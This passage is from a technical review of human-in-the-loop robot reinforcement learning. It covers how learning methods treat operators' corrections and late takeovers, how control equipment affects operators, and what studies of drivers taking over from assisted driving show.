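Both observations could be right for different tasks. Even a careful operator may have to improvise when hanging a floppy knot, while a rigid part with one correct position leaves little room to vary. The measurement can also mislead. *VOLT* (2026), a later study of the same speed-up problem, suggests that a fixed goal position by itself makes nearby actions look more consistent. SiLRI's rule would then do little harm in the easy parts, where many actions work, but the critic would have to learn something that the robot could have learned faster by copying.

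A separate team, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), argues in *BEE* that one spread per situation is too coarse. When operators corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large for the arm's most variable joint as for its most consistent one. BEE therefore sets a separate tolerance for each direction. In the obstacle example, the policy could go left or right but would have to copy the operator's height closely, whereas SiLRI's single tolerance could also let it drift up or down.

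BEE starts from a vision-language-action model and learns small adjustments to the movements the model proposes. It also predicts the operator's correction relative to that proposal, because otherwise an operator who always steers to the same point would look inconsistent whenever the proposals varied. On one of the team's hardest tasks, hanging a snack packet on a rack, BEE raised success from 0% to 85%. A version with a single tolerance per situation succeeded far less often, and a version that ignored the proposals did worse than one with no model of the corrections.

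SiLRI scored 0% on the same task, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence against its rule, as the BEE team acknowledges, because SiLRI trained its policy from scratch and had only 90 episodes for a task that takes up to a minute.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SiLRI, estimates the range of possible results instead of the operator's reliability. It trains a critic to predict a distribution of future rewards for each action. The robot earns 10 for success and loses 1 for the step before a takeover. During training, it considers several actions and takes the one with the best predicted results in the bad cases, so if two actions have the same average, it avoids the one that sometimes leads to a takeover and a failure. GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF. It mainly addresses operators stepping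 in at different moments, and it does not decide whose action to copy.

### What a narrow spread might mean

SiLRI cannot detect when a consistent operator is wrong. Suppose the operator always pulls the jammed plug back hard, at −0.8 along the direction of the socket, when a gentle push at +0.2 would free it. With a spread of 0.02, the policy has to stay within 0.47 of the operator's average, so the closest it may get to the right action is about −0.33, which is still backwards. The critic may learn that pushing is better, but the multiplier keeps rising while the policy breaks the limit. In practice the multiplier rises slowly, so the policy might follow the critic past the limit for a while.

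The problem is likely to be worse with a single operator, because one person's habit produces a narrow spread, while two people with different habits produce a wide one even if one of them is right. Having few corrections can also make the spread look narrower than it is, and the BEE paper warns that its estimates are less reliable where corrections are rare.

Mo and colleagues tested something close to this on the sandbag task. In their main experiments, operators steered the arm back towards a good path. In a variant, operators always moved the arm away from danger to a safe region instead, which did not necessarily bring the robot closer to finishing. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. SiLRI's success rate also rose sharply at one point in training and then dropped again. The experiment covered one task, but it suggests that corrections with a different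 purpose can do a lot of harm to a method that measures only how the operator acts.

The natural fix is to judge the operator's actions by their value, as OHP-RL does. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a more cautious version for recorded demonstrations. The method trains several critics, uses their disagreement to estimate how uncertain their scores are, and weights each demonstrated action by the probability that it is better than the policy's current one.

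Such methods rely on a critic that is weak at the start of training, when the robot most needs guidance. A critic that has seen no successes scores all actions about the same, so OHP-RL's target for the weight begins near one half, whether the correction is good or bad. Consistency can be measured from the first 20 demonstrations, before the robot has tried anything, which is the main practical argument for SiLRI's measure despite its flaws.

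## The view that the operator's conditions should be improved first

The methods described so far accept clumsy corrections and try to interpret them well. Other researchers look for the cause of the clumsiness. In the plug episode, the operator fumbled from step 55 to step 64 because the mouse and the arm did not feel aligned. An algorithm needs a very accurate critic to discount those ten steps, and a new critic for every task. Aligning the mouse with the arm would prevent the fumble in all later episodes, whichever algorithm is used.

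The argument for improving the operator's conditions first is most convincing when the same cause repeatedly produces the same bad movement. An operator who sees the robot through a delayed video feed will overshoot on every shift, so collecting more data will not average out the error, and a policy trained to copy the data will learn it. Nobody has directly compared the cost of preventing bad corrections with the cost of filtering them out, but several experiments show how much an operator's performance depends on the equipment.

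### Better controls

The team behind *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested three features of the controls.

The first was how many parts of the robot an operator can move at once. On a mobile robot, operators often use the hand controllers to steer the base, waist, head and arms in turn, switching between modes. The team compared this with a setup in which software moved the waist automatically and the operator's headset steered the base and head. The median time to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table fell 53%, from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds, and the median time to wipe two spots on a table fell 43%, from 27.0 to 15.3 seconds. Each median comes from 30 trials.

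The second condition was delay. In a simulation, operators moved a gripper to targets of different sizes while the team added delay to the controls. With a 2 cm target, the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 with 200 milliseconds and 62 with 800. The operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up, and then steers back. In the plug episode, 200 milliseconds is two steps, so an operator who nudged the plug the wrong way would send two more wrong commands before noticing and need two more to undo them.

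The report adds up the delay as

total delay = command link + processing + slowest body part + video

Suppose these take 20, 10, 150 and 60 milliseconds, for a total of 240, and the gripper is the slowest part. A faster arm would not shorten the delay. Processing delay is also easy to underestimate, because some smoothing filters that run in under 0.01 milliseconds still made the robot's movement trail the command by more than 200 milliseconds. Reducing the total below about 100 milliseconds brought little further benefit.

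The third feature was compliance, meaning the robot gives way a little when it touches something. A stiff robot tries to reach the commanded position even if a door hinge or a table is in the way, so the operator has to keep adjusting the command. An experienced operator did each of four tasks 30 times in each mode.

| Task | Success, stiff | Success, compliant | Peak force, stiff | Peak force, compliant |
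|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 100% | 100% | 11 N | 12 N |
| Open a door | 83% | 100% | 121 N | 35 N |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 80% | 100% | 94 N | 29 N |
| Carry a box with two hands | 87% | 100% | 73 N and 85 N | 33 N and 26 N |

Compliance made no difference in stacking, which involves little contact, but it helped in all three tasks with sustained contact. A plug scraping against a plate is more like the sustained-contact tasks.

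These experiments involved few operators and measured complete tasks that the operator controlled from the start. A correction begins partway through a movement the operator did not choose, so the same improvements could matter more or less for corrections.

### A smoother takeover

Some designs address the moment of takeover. If each position of the operator's hand always corresponds to one position of the robot's hand, the robot will jump when the operator takes over, unless the operator matches its pose first. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) aims to reduce such jumps for robot hands with fingers by using a relative mapping, in which the robot's hand starts from its current pose and follows changes in the operator's hand.

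*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) keeps the policy running while the operator pushes on a handle attached to the robot, and the computer records the push as an adjustment to the policy's action. The operator can feel the motion the policy is producing, which is impossible in a full takeover because the policy has stopped. The method also discourages very large corrections. This keeps the data close to situations the policy was trained on, but presumably makes the method less useful when the robot is heading somewhere completely wrong.

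Jiang and colleagues try to eliminate the lag with a headset that shows the robot's planned movement in the real workspace, so the operator can take over before the error occurs. This preview can show that the plug is about to go too far left, but probably not that the gripper is holding it too loosely. Headsets also become uncomfortable sooner than screens do.

### Telling operators when not to help

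Even with good controls, operators need to know when to use them. Zhao and colleagues, who developed SiLRI, wrote a procedure for this:

1. Control the robot fully for the first three to five episodes, and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, take over in the next episode at the point where the deviation begins.
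4. If it fails five episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

Zhao and colleagues found that operators who stepped in at every small mistake made training less efficient, because the policy came to rely on them. Constant interventions also leave the critic with little data on where the policy's own mistakes lead. The loss of efficiency was greatest for methods that learn mainly from the reward, such as HIL-SERL.

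Cleaner evidence comes from *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, in which Liu and colleagues replaced the human operator with fixed rules, a system they call AutoSERL. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from a recorded demonstration, the software steers it back. The robot learned to insert a plug less well when the team lowered this limit to 5 mm, which caused frequent interventions, or raised it to 4 cm. AutoSERL normally stops helping once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in an episode. When the team removed this rule from a drawer-opening task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

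Zhao and colleagues admit that it is "impractical for human operators to strictly follow" their procedure. An operator would have to judge what counts as a severe deviation, remember where earlier ones happened and count failures while watching a moving robot.

The procedure also changes what a takeover means. EIL treats every step that the operator lets pass as acceptable, except for those just before a takeover. Under the second rule, the operator lets the worst wandering pass on purpose, so EIL would learn to treat wandering as acceptable. An algorithm that learns from the timing of takeovers must therefore take the operator's instructions into account.

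Other teams tell operators what to do after taking over. *RaC* (2025) has them first bring the robot back to a familiar position and then show the right movement. An on-screen heatmap shows them where the grippers went during the original demonstrations. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator returns control as soon as the robot can recover from its position, which fits HIL-SERL's warning against long corrections that end in success.

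### Feedback after every attempt

Instructions work better if operators find out whether they are following them. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues at Siemens describe a system that reviews each recording as soon as the operator finishes. They tested it on a humanoid robot.

At 2.5-second intervals in the recording, a vision-language model compares the camera images with captioned pictures of an expert doing the task, and estimates which part of the task the robot is in and how far it has got. Other software checks for jerky movement, stalls, commands near the robot's limits, and a gripper that keeps opening and closing. A language model then combines the results into advice on what went wrong, when, and what to change, such as gripping an object at its far edge to leave room for the other hand.

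The team first checked the system against an expert reviewer on 100 recordings, 28 of which were failures. The system flagged 26 recordings as failures, 24 of them correctly, and missed four failures, mostly when something partly blocked the camera's view. Its advice took 43 seconds to arrive, or about 20 if the analysis began during the attempt. The expert needed only 15 seconds, so the system's advantage is that it does not take up an expert's time.

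In a pilot study, three novices did one or two tasks, with 30 attempts per task.

| Task | Operator | Feedback | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a box | 1 | Yes | 93% | 41.6 s |
| Put an object in a box | 3 | Yes | 80% | 49.2 s |
| Pass an object between hands | 1 | No | 67% | 45.4 s |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | No | 53% | 71.8 s |
| Pass an object between hands | 3 | Yes | 87% | 51.0 s |

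The results favor feedback, but three operators are too few to show much. Only the second task compares operators with and without feedback, and only one of them received it. If feedback had no effect, that operator would still do best about one time in three. Operators under the same conditions differed by 13 percentage points on each task, not much less than the 20 points between operators 3 and 1 on the second task. Operator 1 was also faster without feedback than operator 3 was with it.

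Narayanan and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. It covered full demonstrations, not corrections, and they have not yet tested whether a policy learns better from the resulting data.

### Robots that ask for help

A different way to improve the job is to stop asking the operator to watch. In 2021, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, moved the gate from the person to the robot. Their robot calls for help in two kinds of situation. It calls in unfamiliar situations, which it detects by training several copies of the policy and measuring how much their actions disagree. It also calls in risky ones, where

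risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

and Q is a critic's estimate of the chance of finishing the task, with later success counting for less. The operator sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software calls for help when novelty or risk is in the top 1% of the values seen so far. Control returns to the robot when its action is close to the operator's and the risk has dropped below its median.

The stricter condition for handing back makes corrections longer but less frequent. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the operator as

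burden = number of takeovers × (cost of switching + actions per takeover)

In a test of ThriftyDAgger, ten people each looked after three simulated robots threading rings onto pegs and played a card-matching game between calls for help. ThriftyDAgger needed 7.9 takeovers and 179 operator actions on average, while SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, needed 22.1 and 234. If each takeover counts as ten more actions, the totals are 258 and 455.

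The robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though people using HG-DAgger had no card game to distract them and watched the robots the whole time. This is good evidence that one person struggles to watch three robots. When people watched a single robot, HG-DAgger did better, but after training its policy still succeeded in only 57 of 100 simulated trials, compared with 73 for ThriftyDAgger.

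Newer systems also give the operator an easier starting point. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), the robot holds still when the gate triggers a request for help, and the operator can discard a bad correction and try again. In *ARMADA* (2025), the robot detects its own failures and rewinds its movement before the operator takes over. Over three rounds of testing, this raised success by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain from Sirius, which needs an operator to watch constantly.

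All of these systems depend on the robot detecting its own mistakes. If a policy is confidently wrong in a familiar situation and the risk estimate is wrong too, the robot won't call the operator.

### Software that takes over

Lin and colleagues went further in October 2026 with UniIntervene++, in which software also makes most of the corrections. At each decision point, a learned scheduler picks one of three controllers:

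- the policy that is being trained
- trajectory correction, which steers the gripper to a reachable point on a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, a program for the task that combines simple movements and gripper commands, using estimates of where the objects are

During training, the scheduler learns a value for each choice, which includes the task reward minus penalties for time and for using either kind of assistance. Suppose CodePolicy would succeed 90% of the time and the penalty for using it is 0.1. Ignoring time, its value is 0.8, so the scheduler chooses it when the policy succeeds 30% of the time and hands control back once that rate exceeds 80%.

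However, a scheduler that always chose assistance would never detect that the policy had improved. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly forces the policy to act alone for a while. If the policy makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, the next unassisted periods get longer.

The team tested the system on five tasks with a real arm, with 60 trials per task after training.

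| Method | Average success | Steps under human control during training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Deng, Gao and colleagues published UniIntervene, the earlier version, in June 2026. It intervenes when estimated progress stalls, but its modules stay fixed while the policy improves.

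With UniIntervene++, a person controlled almost none of the steps, but software and the person together controlled 56%, about the same as the operator's share with HIL-SERL. The robot needed less help as training went on. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The full system's success rate was 88% on the ring task and 85% on towel folding. Without CodePolicy, both rates fell to zero. Without trajectory correction, they fell to 50% and 47%. When the scheduler chose at random with fixed probabilities instead of learning, the rates were 75% and 80%, so most of the benefit came from having good helpers rather than from learning when to use them.

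### Whether the software removes the operator's errors

UniIntervene++ removes some errors because software does not get tired or distracted and does not need ten steps to get used to the robot's pose. Its timing can still be wrong if the scheduler's values are wrong, but those values keep improving with experience.

Other errors can remain in the demonstrations. If the person who recorded the path took a detour, trajectory correction will steer the robot back to the detour. The test of whether the policy can manage alone also uses that path, so a policy that found a much shorter route might fail the test and get less time to practise. Similarly, if CodePolicy's estimate of the socket's position is always 5 mm too far left, it will make the same mistake every time, and a method like SiLRI would treat that consistency as a sign of reliability.

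The task reward offers some protection. UniIntervene++ trains its policy as HIL-SERL does, without copying the corrections, so the policy can learn to drop movements that waste time. AutoSERL trains in a similar way and learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a poor demonstration that took 99. This result covers only one task, but it suggests reinforcement learning can remove a detour that the software keeps repeating.

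The human share of 0.77% also leaves out the work of recording demonstrations, providing a program for each task, and being ready to take over if the robot does something unsafe. On the USB task, the operator controlled the robot for roughly 17 seconds of a 29-minute run, mostly early in training, but had to be available throughout.

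## When operators take over, and how late

Methods that learn from the timing of takeovers, such as EIL and RLIF, assume that a takeover comes soon after the bad action that caused it. If real operators step in much later, or for some other reason, these methods penalize the wrong actions.

### What sets off a takeover

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people who already knew how to steer a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks (lifting a block, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg) while the arm learned with HIL-SERL. Participants watched two camera views, one of the whole workspace and one of the gripper, and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and participants controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of those steps.

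For each task, the team trained a reference policy on the task reward and used its critic to measure how well the robot was doing at each moment. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, and V\*(s) is the value of the situation itself.

If operators react to single bad actions, the ratio

Q\*(s, robot's action) / Q\*(s, best action)

should be lower at takeovers than at other times. It was almost the same. A difference appeared only when the team measured progress over the last k steps:

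V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ)

Takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the value had levelled off or fallen, for every participant and every task. The team then used each measure to predict takeovers in held-out recordings.

| Prediction rule | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's action is poor | 11% | 45% |
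| Progress has stalled or reversed | 18% | 61% |

The best progress rule predicted a takeover when value had dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps. With γ at 0.99, that is like slipping from 40 steps short of the goal to 67, so the rule detects setbacks more than pauses. More than four in five of its predictions were wrong. Progress explains takeovers better than single actions do, but much about their exact timing remains unexplained.

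The first measure's failure is understandable, because nearly every action scores close to 1 unless it does something hard to undo. An action that adds two steps to the robot's task, for example, has a ratio of 0.99², or about 0.98. A person watching the arm could hardly see such a small difference. Operators probably respond to errors that have piled up, because those are the ones they can see.

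The study also had only eight participants, and its protocol had them step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the instructions partly account for the link between takeovers and progress. The arm was simulated and could not break anything, so people may have let it struggle for longer than they would a real one. The study's measure comes from a learned critic, whose scores may be unreliable in the unusual situations an untrained robot gets into.

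For the plug episode, the finding suggests that the takeover at step 55 is evidence about the stretch before it, but little evidence about step 54 in particular. The finding doesn't settle how long that stretch should be, because the nine-step window is the one that best predicted takeovers and does not measure any operator's lag.

### What a late takeover costs

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late takeovers by using software in place of a person to correct a simulated humanoid, which is too hard for people to steer. The software summed the squared differences between the policy's actions and an expert policy's over a recent window and took over when the sum passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. They then trained HG-DAgger on the same amount of expert data each time. Its average reward was 4,165 with prompt takeovers, 3,714 with moderately late ones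 and 3,343 with the latest ones, the last about 20% below the first.

Operators can also take over too early. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a scripted expert take over at one of six fixed steps while a simulated robot opened a drawer and then grasped an object in an unfamiliar pose. After training on the same number of expert actions, the policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over at step 0 and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An expert who takes over at step 0 uses many of those actions to open the drawer, which the robot can already do.

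The two results are compatible. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the expert hands control back once it is safe, so an early takeover requires only a few expert actions. In *TimelyDAgger*, the expert finishes the episode, so an early takeover requires many more.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated a late human operator with a rule that takes over only after the robot has failed. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and starting model, corrections collected this way taught the policy less than the same number of expert actions from complete demonstrations. On a real robot that had to plug in a cable, however, corrections worked better than complete demonstrations, so the simulated operator may be worse than real ones.

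Their method also estimates lateness from the log. A takeover probably came too late if the expert's first movements undo what the robot was just doing, and too early if the policy would have made the same movements itself. The operator in the plug episode starts by pulling the plug back, so this test would correctly classify the takeover as late. The signal is noisier with real people, since the operators in *ROVE* sometimes pulled the robot's hand back while they were still adjusting to its pose.

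### Learning from takeovers that came late

Zhu and colleagues propose asking the operator. People are bad at estimating a delay in exact numbers, but they usually know afterwards roughly how late they were. Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), therefore uses four levels, which they wrote for driving:

1. The car has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. The car will crash within ten steps, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task.
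3. The attempt will end unless the operator acts immediately.
4. The car has already crashed, or the operator cannot save it.

LfDI treats the level as a threshold α. It assumes that each action has some true cost and that the operator takes over once the total cost of the last 30 steps exceeds α. A distracted or trusting operator has a high α and lets more errors build up.

This gives a rule for comparing two stretches of driving. Suppose stretch i ended in a takeover when the operator's level was αᵢ, and stretch j passed without one when it was αⱼ. Then the cost of stretch i is above αᵢ, and the cost of stretch j is at most αⱼ. If αᵢ ≥ αⱼ, stretch i has the higher cost. If αᵢ < αⱼ, the two can't be ranked, because the operator was more lenient during stretch j and may have let something worse pass.

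A neural network then learns a cost for each action from these comparisons. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the total learned costs of the two stretches, the network's probability that i was worse is

e^Cᵢ / (e^Cᵢ + e^Cⱼ)

With totals of 3 and 1, that probability is 88%. Training raises it for every pair that the rule can order. In the plug episode, the stretch would run from step 25 to step 54. The carrying movement of steps 25 to 39 also appears in many stretches without a takeover, while the steering to the left rarely does. The network can therefore get the comparisons right most easily by putting most of the cost on the steering, and nobody has to mark when the steering began.

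Comparisons alone turned out to be too loose a guide. The team therefore adds random noise to the operator's own actions and trains the network to give each noisy action a cost equal to the size of the noise, so a nudge of 0.3 away from what the operator did costs 0.3. Without this second source of training, the car's policy crashed or left the road in 99% of highway drives. The final policy π minimises

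c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a_h‖²

where c is the learned cost and a_h is the operator's action. The first term applies to every recorded situation and the second only to those in which the operator was driving. LfDI thus corrects for when the operator acted but still assumes that the actions themselves were right.

People supervised all three driving tests in a simple two-dimensional simulator where the operator controls only acceleration and steering. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

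| Test with human operators | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Unprotected left turn | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the highway, the LfDI car also travelled nearly twice as far as the HG-DAgger car. The gap may have been largest there because the highway test had more than 2,200 takeovers to learn from, the most of any test. The advantage at the left turn is small compared with the variation in the results. EIL probably did so badly because it treats everything outside its window as acceptable, which is wrong when operators let serious errors continue.

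The humanoid test involved no human timing, because software decided when to take over and an expert policy did the correcting. With 150 takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863 and HG-DAgger 3,344, each with a standard deviation of more than 300. This is weaker support than the highway result.

In the driving tests, the team gave operators a target level at which to step in and, to imitate growing trust, raised it as the policy improved. Operators reported the level at which they had actually stepped in. When the team used the targets instead of these reports as training labels, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, still lower than HG-DAgger's.

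Those targets also mean the researchers staged some of the delay, but operators sometimes unintentionally reacted too late, and sometimes took over when a crash was already unavoidable. The driving tests show that LfDI copes with late takeovers by people. They do not compare prompt and late takeovers by the same people, so the best measurement of how much delay hurts performance still comes from software.

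### Moving the blame back in time

A simpler approach is to assume a typical lag. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) of Chef Robotics train a small network to raise an alarm when a two-armed sandwich-making robot's attempt goes wrong. The robot's software already flags when an operator is in control, but they call this flag a lagging indicator because the operator reacts some time after the mistake.

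The labeling rule marks the period from 1.5 seconds before the takeover to 3 seconds after it as failure. When the network is trained to detect failures, it skips the data from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, because the robot may or may not have been in trouble by then. Everything earlier is labeled good.

The next table applies the rule to the plug episode, in which the error begins at step 40. It also shows what would have happened if the operator had taken over earlier or later.

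| Takeover | Lag | Ignored steps | Steps labelled bad before the takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43 | 0.3 s | 0–27 | 28–42 | Catches all 3 bad steps but mislabels 12 good ones |
| Step 55 | 1.5 s | 5–39 | 40–54 | Catches all 15 bad steps and mislabels none |
| Step 70 | 3.0 s | 20–54 | 55–69 | Catches 15 bad steps and ignores the other 15 |

The middle row is perfect only because the invented lag happens to equal the shift. In the last row, where the operator is later than expected, the rule misses some bad steps, but the ignored stretch keeps the network from learning that they were good. A very prompt operator causes more trouble, because the rule then marks harmless steps as bad. In the original episode, the label also covers steps 55 to 84, which include most of the real recovery. That is reasonable for an alarm, which has to recognise that the plug is still stuck, but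 it would be a bad way to judge the operator's actions.

Sa and colleagues tested the labels on 134 attempts with 333 takeovers, holding back 24 attempts. They compared a network trained only on mistakes that people had marked by hand with one that also learned from the takeovers, and set both to give false alarms on 5% of frames. The network trained only on marked mistakes raised an alarm before the operator reacted in 35% of cases, with a median warning 1.2 seconds before the takeover. The network that also learned from takeovers did so in 95% of cases, with a median warning of 2.4 seconds.

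The network's accuracy scores partly reflect how the team built the test, because the held-back labels also came from takeovers. The warning time avoids this problem because the team measured it from the raw flag, and it gives a hint about operators' lag. Sa and colleagues note that the network's predictions trail the true failure by several seconds. If that applies to these alarms, operators at this sandwich station were often well over 1.5 seconds late. The experiment does not show that 1.5 seconds is the right number, because versions with a two-second shift and a longer ignored stretch also beat the networks trained without takeovers.

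The effect on the robot is less certain. It completed 17 of 20 sandwiches when the team used the network to drop failing frames from the policy's training data, and 14 of 20 when they only gave corrections extra weight, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Takeovers in real traffic

There is far more data on takeovers by car drivers than by robot operators, but much of it measures how quickly drivers respond to a request from the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, defines takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first conscious input. An operator watching a learning robot usually gets no request, so this interval has no starting point.

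Takeovers that drivers initiate themselves are a closer match to operator takeovers in robot learning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 of them, collected from 364 drivers on real roads. About 60% were turns, lane changes, or stops at lights and signs, which drivers would have made anyway. The analysis covers 6,206 of the others, in which the car was following its lane or another vehicle.

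In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second, so the logged takeover time is fairly accurate for cars. But the danger often kept growing afterwards. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing in when the driver took control, and in 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Even when skilled people use familiar controls, their corrections take a moment to work.

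Drivers also seemed to react to accumulated trouble, which fits the finding that operators do so. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how people brake and used it to simulate what a human driver would have done over the preceding second. They compared the real and simulated rates at which the car was using up the gap to the car ahead. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second uses up 0.25 of the gap per second. If the simulated driver would have cut that to 0.24, the excess is 0.01. Each 0.01 of excess raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. However, adding the excess to other information about speed and distance improved predictions only slightly.

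Drivers can also take over when the car has made no mistake. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. Software controlled the speed, and the drivers recorded a spoken reason each time they took over. The 17 drivers with usable data took over 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver counted equally, 53.7% of the takeovers came from personal preference, 27.7% from traffic situations that the system was not built to handle, and 12.3% from wrong sensor or map data.

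The most common preference was for driving slightly above the speed limit. A car that learned from these interventions with RLIF would learn to treat obeying the limit as a mistake. Preferences also varied a lot between drivers. Six drivers accounted for more than 80% of the cases of delayed slowing for a lower limit, so the same behaviour by the car would count as a mistake with one driver but not with another.

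Even one person does not respond the same way throughout the seconds after a takeover. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a driver who misjudges distances, overreacts to things that approach quickly, and acts after a short delay. The model updates the strength of each effect from the driver's actions as the takeover unfolds. In tests with 41 drivers, outside real traffic, it predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than a version with fixed values. Assuming a single reaction time for all operators is likely to be even cruder than using those fixed values.

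Operators probably take over a robot arm more slowly than drivers take over a car. A driver sits inside the car, feels it move, and can use the wheel and pedals without first matching them to the car's position. An arm operator watches from outside or through cameras and may have to control six directions of movement and a gripper. A driver can easily see that the car ahead is getting closer, but a plug held at a slight angle looks much like one held correctly. A driver also has to act before a collision, whereas the operator of an arm that is scraping a plug against a plate can often let it try again.

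### Slow, or waiting to see

That last difference matters because a late takeover may be deliberate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a tracked robot explore four simulated tunnels. They could help once in each tunnel, by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The robot's run was a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. The researchers planted a failure in each tunnel and used ten seconds after the robot got stuck as the reference moment.

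Novices stepped in significantly earlier than participants with more experience of robots, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own and took over closer to the reference moment. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by then. The later help was also better. The researchers simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention, and it explored more ground after help from experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone, while help from novices made no clear difference. Only five participants were in the most experienced group, but the result suggests that a late takeover is not always a lapse.

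Some teams require operators to wait before taking over. In a test of *WildOS* (2026), a system for outdoor robots that search for objects, the operator steps in only after the robot has stayed within a 10-metre radius for more than 60 seconds without getting closer to its goal. Under SiLRI's procedure, operators also let the robot wander at first. Without knowing the rule, a reader can't tell from the timing of these takeovers when an error began.

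Zhu and colleagues saw both kinds of delay in their own tests. Some operators did not react in time, and others watched a mistake develop and seemed to wait for the car to recover. The two delays look the same in the log. If the operator in the plug episode was looking away from step 40 to step 54, the lack of a takeover is not evidence about those steps. If the operator was watching and chose to wait, the error looked recoverable to them, which is useful information even though they were wrong. LfDI would give both cases the same level if the plug ended up equally stuck, so it can learn how bad the error became but not what the operator thought as it developed.

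### What would settle the dispute

The cleanest test would plant errors in a real arm at known moments. Software could push the gripper off course at step 40 in some attempts but not in others, and some of the errors would be small enough for the policy to recover from. The operator would press a button on noticing a problem, take over only when it seemed necessary, and then give a reason aloud, as the Porsche drivers did. Recording when the error began, when the operator noticed it and when they took over would show how much of the delay came from slow noticing and how much from choosing to wait. Jiang and colleagues came close to this design by planting failures, but their participants placed points on a map instead of steering.

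Researchers could then train EIL, RLIF, LfDI and a ValueFormer-style shifted label on the same recordings, along with a version given the exact time each error began. If that version did hardly any better than the others, the dispute would have little practical importance. If it did much better, the right fix would depend on how much the lags varied. Researchers could measure each operator's lag once and shift the labels to match if it stayed nearly constant. If lags varied widely from one takeover to the next, comparing whole stretches of behaviour, as LfDI does, would be more promising. The operators should also get different instructions in different sessions, since a rule about when to step in could affect the lag more than any trait of the operator.

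## How good and how consistent the corrections are

Whether a robot should copy corrections or judge them with a critic depends partly on how well people steer after taking over and how consistent their corrections are.

### Corrections scored against a better policy

The most detailed measurements come from the study in which eight people supervised a simulated arm that was learning with HIL-SERL. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored the operators' actions with the critic of their reference policy. The only reward comes at success, so the critic's value for an action is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the goal if the robot acts perfectly afterwards. Taking the logarithm recovers n, and an action's score is

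n(s, a) / n(s, a\*)

where a\* is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 2 means that the robot will take twice as long to finish. The operators' actions during corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for actions in ordinary demonstrations. Corrections were worse than demonstrations for every participant.

The ranking is easier to believe than the size of the gap. If the plug is 40 steps from success and the operator nudges it the wrong way, the robot needs 42 steps and the nudge scores 42/40 = 1.05. To score 3.16 at that distance, one movement would have to add 86 steps, as dropping the plug might. The same nudge one step from success would score 3. The average therefore suggests that many poor actions came close to the goal, that some did lasting damage, or that the critic was wrong in unusual situations. Corrections tend to start in such situations,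 so critic errors may explain part of the gap with demonstrations.

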